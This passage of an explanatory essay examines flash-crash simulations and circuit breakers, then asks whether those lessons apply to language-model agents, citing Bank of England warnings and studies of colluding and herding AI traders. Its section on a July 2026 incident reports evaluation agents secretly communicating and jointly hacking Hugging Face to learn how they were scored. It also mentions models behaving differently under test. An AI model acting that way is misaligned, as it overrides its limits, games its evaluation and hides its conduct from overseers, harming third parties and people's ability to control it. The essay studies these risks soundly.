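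The researchers based their conclusion on how fast the crashes spread, and did not simulate a regulator stepping in. Every order book in the model did have an automatic five-second pause, triggered when a price fell 1.3% within a second, but crashes still spread. A pause gives buyers time to return, but it doesn't reduce anyone's debt. Every run included the pauses, so the results don't show how much worse the crashes would have been without them.

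Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) at the Bank of England tested a circuit breaker in *The deeds of speed*. Their model has one asset and five traders: two market makers, a bargain hunter who buys when the price is below what the asset seems to be worth, a trend follower who sells when prices fall, and one who trades at random. They set some of the model's parameters by matching its prices to data on the pound-dollar exchange rate.

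When all five traded about equally often, prices were stable. The researchers then made one market maker and the trend follower much faster than the others, and a single large random order could start a crash. The fast market maker withdrew its bids, the trend follower sold, and the price collapsed before the bargain hunter could buy. Large crashes happened only if both the market maker and the trend follower were fast. Crashes in this model require no debt or outside shock, so simple traders can evidently produce a flash crash in more than one way.

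Crashes became rarer when the researchers halted trading for five minutes after a large price move. Part of this benefit comes from their assumption that all five traders trade equally often for five minutes after each halt, which keeps prices stable in their model even without a halt. They also warn that real traders might change their behaviour in response to such a rule, for instance by hurrying to sell before a halt.

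The two studies don't contradict each other, since exchanges set up circuit breakers in advance.

### How far to trust the model

On 6 May 2010, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. The Oxford model has no arbitrageurs or futures, and its crashes spread only through funds that have borrowed money. It therefore shows that borrowing could be enough to spread a crash, but not that it spread the 2010 crash. The researchers suggest comparing the two mechanisms in future work.

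They also had to make many assumptions. Banks keep their margin terms private, so the researchers had no data on tolerance. Their results depend heavily on it, so a bank would be unwise to treat 1.03 as a safe level. They also had no data on how often the distressed seller in 2010 placed its orders, and chose an average of ten seconds between orders because it seemed reasonable. All their funds start with the same capital and leverage, and none bets on falling prices. The portfolios are random, although public filings would provide some real ones.

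Participants in the model don't adapt. A fund can't choose to sell its most liquid assets first, and a bank can't delay a margin call to avoid driving down prices. Traders also forget the crash immediately, so the simulated market calms down once the forced selling ends, whereas the real market stayed volatile. The researchers set off the first crash themselves, so the model can help explain how crashes spread but not how often they begin.

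Even with better data, it is hard to calibrate such models, that is, to choose parameters that make their output match the real world. The Oxford researchers took some parameters from the 2010 crash and then checked that their simulated prices had the general features of real ones, such as extreme changes that were more common than a bell curve would predict and volatile periods that tended to persist. But very different rules can produce the same general features. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) argues that this kind of check can be inadequate and that researchers should calibrate models rigorously to records of actual transactions.

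Wooldridge's group has since worked on making calibration easier. Trying out parameters blindly can take a huge number of simulations. Knowing the gradient, which is how much the output changes when each parameter changes slightly, would help researchers decide which way to adjust each one. But simulated traders make yes-or-no decisions, which don't give useful gradients. If a trader buys whenever a signal exceeds 0.50, raising the signal from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 produces an order.

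Dyer, Quera-Bofarull and colleagues, including Wooldridge, got around this in *Gradient-Assisted Calibration for Financial Agent-Based Models* (2023) by letting traders make their usual yes-or-no decisions but calculating the gradient as if the decisions were gradual. They tested the method on a market with 1,000 traders and one asset by trying to recover four parameters. Their "observed" prices came from the same model, so they knew the right answers. This is a sensible first test, but it is easier than using real prices, which no model fits perfectly.

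In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, including Wooldridge, later used gradients to calibrate simulations of companies, an epidemic and a society that gathers sugar. This took less computing than similar methods without gradients. But they note that several sets of parameters can often reproduce the same data, so different market conditions might explain the same crash. They also expect any model of a complex system to be at least partly wrong.

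Neither study applies these methods to the flash-crash model. Faster calibration would let researchers find more of the parameter settings that fit the events of 6 May 2010, but they would also need data on margin terms, funds' holdings and other crashes to choose between them.

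## Whether the lesson holds for today's AI agents

The traders in the Oxford simulation follow fixed rules, as did the program that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions and can use tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account. It can read the news, change its plans and write to other agents. These differences weaken the analogy with the crash, but some of them also make accidents more likely.

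### How the agents differ

High-frequency traders reacted within fractions of a second, whereas a language-model agent acting as a financial adviser takes seconds to read the news, choose investments and place trades. This weakens the analogy with the flash crash, because people would have more time to notice trouble. But they could hardly check millions of agents one by one in that time. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic.

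The firms that traded on 6 May were each trying to make money or protect what they had. Agents that shop, negotiate or invest for different people also serve separate interests, so the analogy is strong for them. It is weaker when one company runs hundreds of agents on a single task, because those agents share a goal. The company also has to worry that they will work together on something it never wanted.

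The programs of 2010 affected one another only through orders and prices, but language-model agents can also send each other messages. In the earlier example of two market makers, each stops bidding because the other might stop. If they could make believable promises to keep bidding, the price would steady. But they could also use such promises to agree to keep prices high. The crash is therefore a poor guide to how agents will behave when they can communicate and adapt.

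Trading firms wrote their own programs and kept them secret, whereas many of today's agents run on a handful of models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. Agents that run on the same model may misread the same news in the same way at the same time. This strengthens the analogy with 2010, when prices fell so far because too many traders sold or stopped buying at once.

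The E-mini traded on one exchange, so a five-second pause there stopped everyone trading it. Agents that trade on an exchange still face its circuit breakers, but there is no single place to halt agents that send emails or write software across the internet. A company that supplies a model can cut off its own customers, but not people who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The analogy is weaker here too, but this difference is worrying, because the pause may have helped end the 2010 crash so quickly.

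### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and several dozen colleagues try to classify what can go wrong when advanced AI agents interact. They argue in their introduction that errors tolerable in isolation could compound in a network of agents, and cite the Kirilenko study of the 2010 crash as part of their evidence. They also argue that it isn't enough for every agent to serve its owner faithfully, because the owners' interests may diverge.

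They sort failures by the agents' goals:

- In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars might both want to avoid a collision and swerve into each other's path.
- In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Fishing fleets might each catch as much as they can until there are no fish left.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Rival shops' pricing programs might keep prices high together.

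Conflict describes the 2010 crash better than miscoordination or collusion does. Each firm protected itself by selling or by no longer bidding, and together they used up the liquidity that all of them needed. The word "conflict" is misleading, though, since most of them weren't trying to hurt anyone. Miscoordination doesn't quite fit because, although nearly all the firms would have preferred an orderly market, each was trying to make money for itself. The crash doesn't look like collusion either, since none of the main explanations involves an agreement among traders.

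Hammond and colleagues add in a footnote that in some failures the agents' goals matter less than their incompetence or vulnerability. The sell program's crude 9% rule seems to be an example. They also list seven risk factors, one of which, "destabilising dynamics", describes the crash better than any of the three failure modes. It covers systems that adapt in response to one another and so produce dangerous feedback loops.

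These distinctions affect which remedy will work. A trading pause can interrupt a feedback loop, but it does little against agents that have learned to collude, because they will continue colluding when trading resumes.

### Simulated traders that learn to collude

The Oxford simulation left open whether cleverer traders would make a market safer. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since simulated traders that learn, and Goldstein summarised two of their 2025 papers in slides for the European Central Bank.

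Their speculators use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated payoff from each action in each situation. After every trade, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the latest result. In a simplified example, the entry for aggressive buying is $100, but the latest attempt earns $40. If new results have a weight of 10%, the entry falls to $94. The program usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries another.

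Speculators who trade aggressively against each other compete away their profits. In the first paper, the programs learned to hold back and made more money than they could have in a competitive market, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When prices contained little random noise, the programs used price triggers, which meant that each held back until the price suggested another was cheating, then traded aggressively as a punishment.

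Suppose each speculator earns $5 a round while all of them hold back. If one cheats, it earns $8 that round, and everyone earns $3 a round afterward. The cheater gains $3 at first but loses $2 in every later round, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

When prices were noisy, the programs colluded through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trading sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs gave up on it too soon. In both cases the market became less liquid, and prices reflected what assets were worth less accurately.

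In the second paper, the speculators could also plan ahead. They learned to buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing a crash-like fall. Their victims would be investors who buy because a price has risen, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

This is collusion, unlike the 2010 crash, which apparently nobody planned. The result suggests that learning can make a market more fragile. But Q-learning programs are far simpler than language models, and a simulated market leaves out much of a real one. Goldstein also mentions early theoretical work suggesting that human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases. The findings still pose a problem for regulators, who usually detect collusion by looking for communication or shared intent.

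### Simulated advisers that sell together

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI advisers that each manage one client's savings. The market has 20 large American shares, and its price movements come from 33 years of real data. Each adviser checks its client's risk daily and trades if necessary. Half of the advisers reduce the client's shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve the shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%.

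Suppose a client has $60,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in shares, and the adviser aims to keep the portfolio's volatility at 12% a year. If volatility rises to 16%, the adviser cuts the shares to 12/16 of their normal value, or $45,000. A million such advisers would sell $15 billion in shares at about the same time. Their selling could make prices more volatile and lead to more sales.

Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the advisers' own trading pushed the market down by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

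Kohli also calculated how many independent opinions the advisers have between them. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

independent opinions = 1 ÷ [(1 − *h*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*)].

Here *h* is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from clients' own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. *c* is the share of the remaining variation that all providers have in common, or 0.48. *H* measures how concentrated the providers are by adding up their squared market shares, and is about 0.66 for today's chatbots. The result is about 2, however many millions of clients there are. If the market were instead split among countless tiny providers, so that *H* was zero, the result would still be only about 3.5.

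Market-wide selling did not increase when the advisers relied on fewer models, even when they had only two independent opinions between them. Their opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, so a shared opinion led to crowding in individual shares. The whole market fell because of the automatic risk rules and the speed with which the advisers acted on them. When advisers with the same opinions reviewed each client only once a month, on different days, the falls were smaller. The faster advisers caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large, though the margins of error were wide. With 5% of the market under management, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

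Kohli then replayed past crashes with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the advisers deepened a fall of about 40% by almost 9 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. The danger therefore seems greatest in sudden crashes.

Kohli generates these advisers' opinions from random numbers and past returns, not with real language models, though the correlations come partly from studies of real models. The risk rules are also much older than language models. In October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion in funds that automatically sold as prices fell. The simulation is good evidence that such rules could be dangerous if millions of AI advisers used them. It is weaker evidence of what language models themselves would do, and it can't reproduce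 a crash that lasts minutes, since it advances a day at a time.

### Warnings from the Bank of England

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that AI agents could make markets more volatile in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from what people intended. This is close to Wooldridge's worry, though she did not mention him or the 2010 crash. She also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

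Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has given similar warnings for longer. In May 2024 he said that AI traders might worsen volatility or collude in ways that evade detection (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

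According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee said that month that harm could arise even if each agent did what its owner intended, but that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions. The article also reports an October survey of financial firms, in which some 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

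Breeden and Hall were describing what could happen. Real markets have recently provided evidence about automatic selling, but not about language-model agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says that funds that borrow to multiply the market's daily gains and losses can deepen a fall, and cites recent volatility in South Korean shares as evidence. Like the indebted funds in the Oxford model, these funds have to sell when prices fall, whether or not any AI is involved.

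### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented accident among language-model agents happened outside trading, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

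The evaluation relied on keeping the agents apart, and anyone who had studied one of them alone would have missed what hundreds did together. This supports Wooldridge's concern about interaction. The agents' behavior looks most like what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, although they mainly have competitive settings in mind.

But interaction only partly explains the break-in, which also required agents skilled at hacking. They broke in deliberately, whereas the trading programs of 2010 crashed the market as a side effect. The case therefore makes it harder to draw a sharp line between the dangers of interacting agents and the dangers of powerful AI. More capable agents can do more harm when they cooperate, and cooperation may let them do things that none of them could do alone.

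If a single agent could have carried out the attack, communication mainly made it larger; if not, the group had an ability that its members lacked. The number of agents involved doesn't show which is true.

Some people would object to calling these agents "rogue", because the word suggests that they rebelled. On this view, the incident was an engineering failure. People trained the agents to get high scores, put them in a hacking test and failed to isolate them properly. The agents then used their hacking skills to learn about their scores. The 2010 sell program similarly did damage by following its 9% rule.

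This reading is appealing because it doesn't require the agents to have minds or grudges, and it puts responsibility on the people who can fix the problem. But it doesn't make the agents less dangerous. Nobody had to program them to attack Hugging Face, and they pursued a score in ways people didn't intend, which is what Christiano warned about. The Bank of England also avoids the word "rogue". Its committee doesn't name any incident, but says recent incidents show a growing risk that agents will act against the intentions of developers and users as they take on more complex tasks with less supervision.

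### Which remedies carry over from markets

Exchanges can use their existing circuit breakers on AI traders, because a halt stops all orders, whoever sent them. Breeden raised the possibility of going further, with a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. But the American market-wide halt begins only when the market falls 7% in a day. In Kohli's simulation, advisers who managed 5% of the market typically added about 1.4% to the fall in a very bad week, so selling could do a good deal of damage without triggering a halt.

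Outside exchanges, regulators would need some other way to stop agents. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests preparing powers in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations. This could work for agents that can't act without a bank or payment company. It would fail against agents that don't need one or have found another route, just as traders' orders went elsewhere on 6 May when the New York Stock Exchange slowed down. A sudden halt could also do harm by leaving bills unpaid if millions of people relied on agents to pay them.

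Bank Underground suggests capping how much an agent's digital wallet can spend, which fits the Oxford researchers' preference for precautions. But agents with individual caps can still move a large sum together. If 100,000 agents can each move $10,000 a day, their combined limit is $1 billion a day. Similarly, slow sellers in the Oxford simulation could together cause a crash.

Regulators could instead try to stop agents from acting at the same moment. When Kohli gave the advisers varied risk settings, spread their trades over time and capped their total participation in the market, the largest falls shrank by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Spreading clients across more AI providers made no difference to these falls, but it did help when false information reached only one provider's model. An error pushed the market down by 1.05% when the provider had 80% of the advisers, and by 0.19%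 when it was one of ten equal providers. But firms might not adopt these measures voluntarily, because an adviser who sells slowly while rivals sell at once may get a worse price.

Testing is also useful for today's agents, provided that people test them together. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. The Bank of England is helping to build Project Logos, a simulated market for language-model traders, partly to learn which features of the traders' design lead to herding. Such tests can miss combinations that nobody thought to try, and results may go out of date whenever a developer updates a model. Breeden also points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. Tests can also be dangerous if the agents are capable enough, as the attack on Hugging Face happened during one.

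Registration would help investigators work out what happened. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the events of 6 May because the exchange recorded which account made each trade. According to Business Quarter, financial institutions will similarly need to establish which AI system started a transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority. Bank Underground suggests compulsory registration of wallets that agents control. Neither measure would catch someone who secretly lets an agent use an ordinary personal account, and records don't stop an accident in progress. Even with full trading records, the authorities took almost five years to arrest Sarao.
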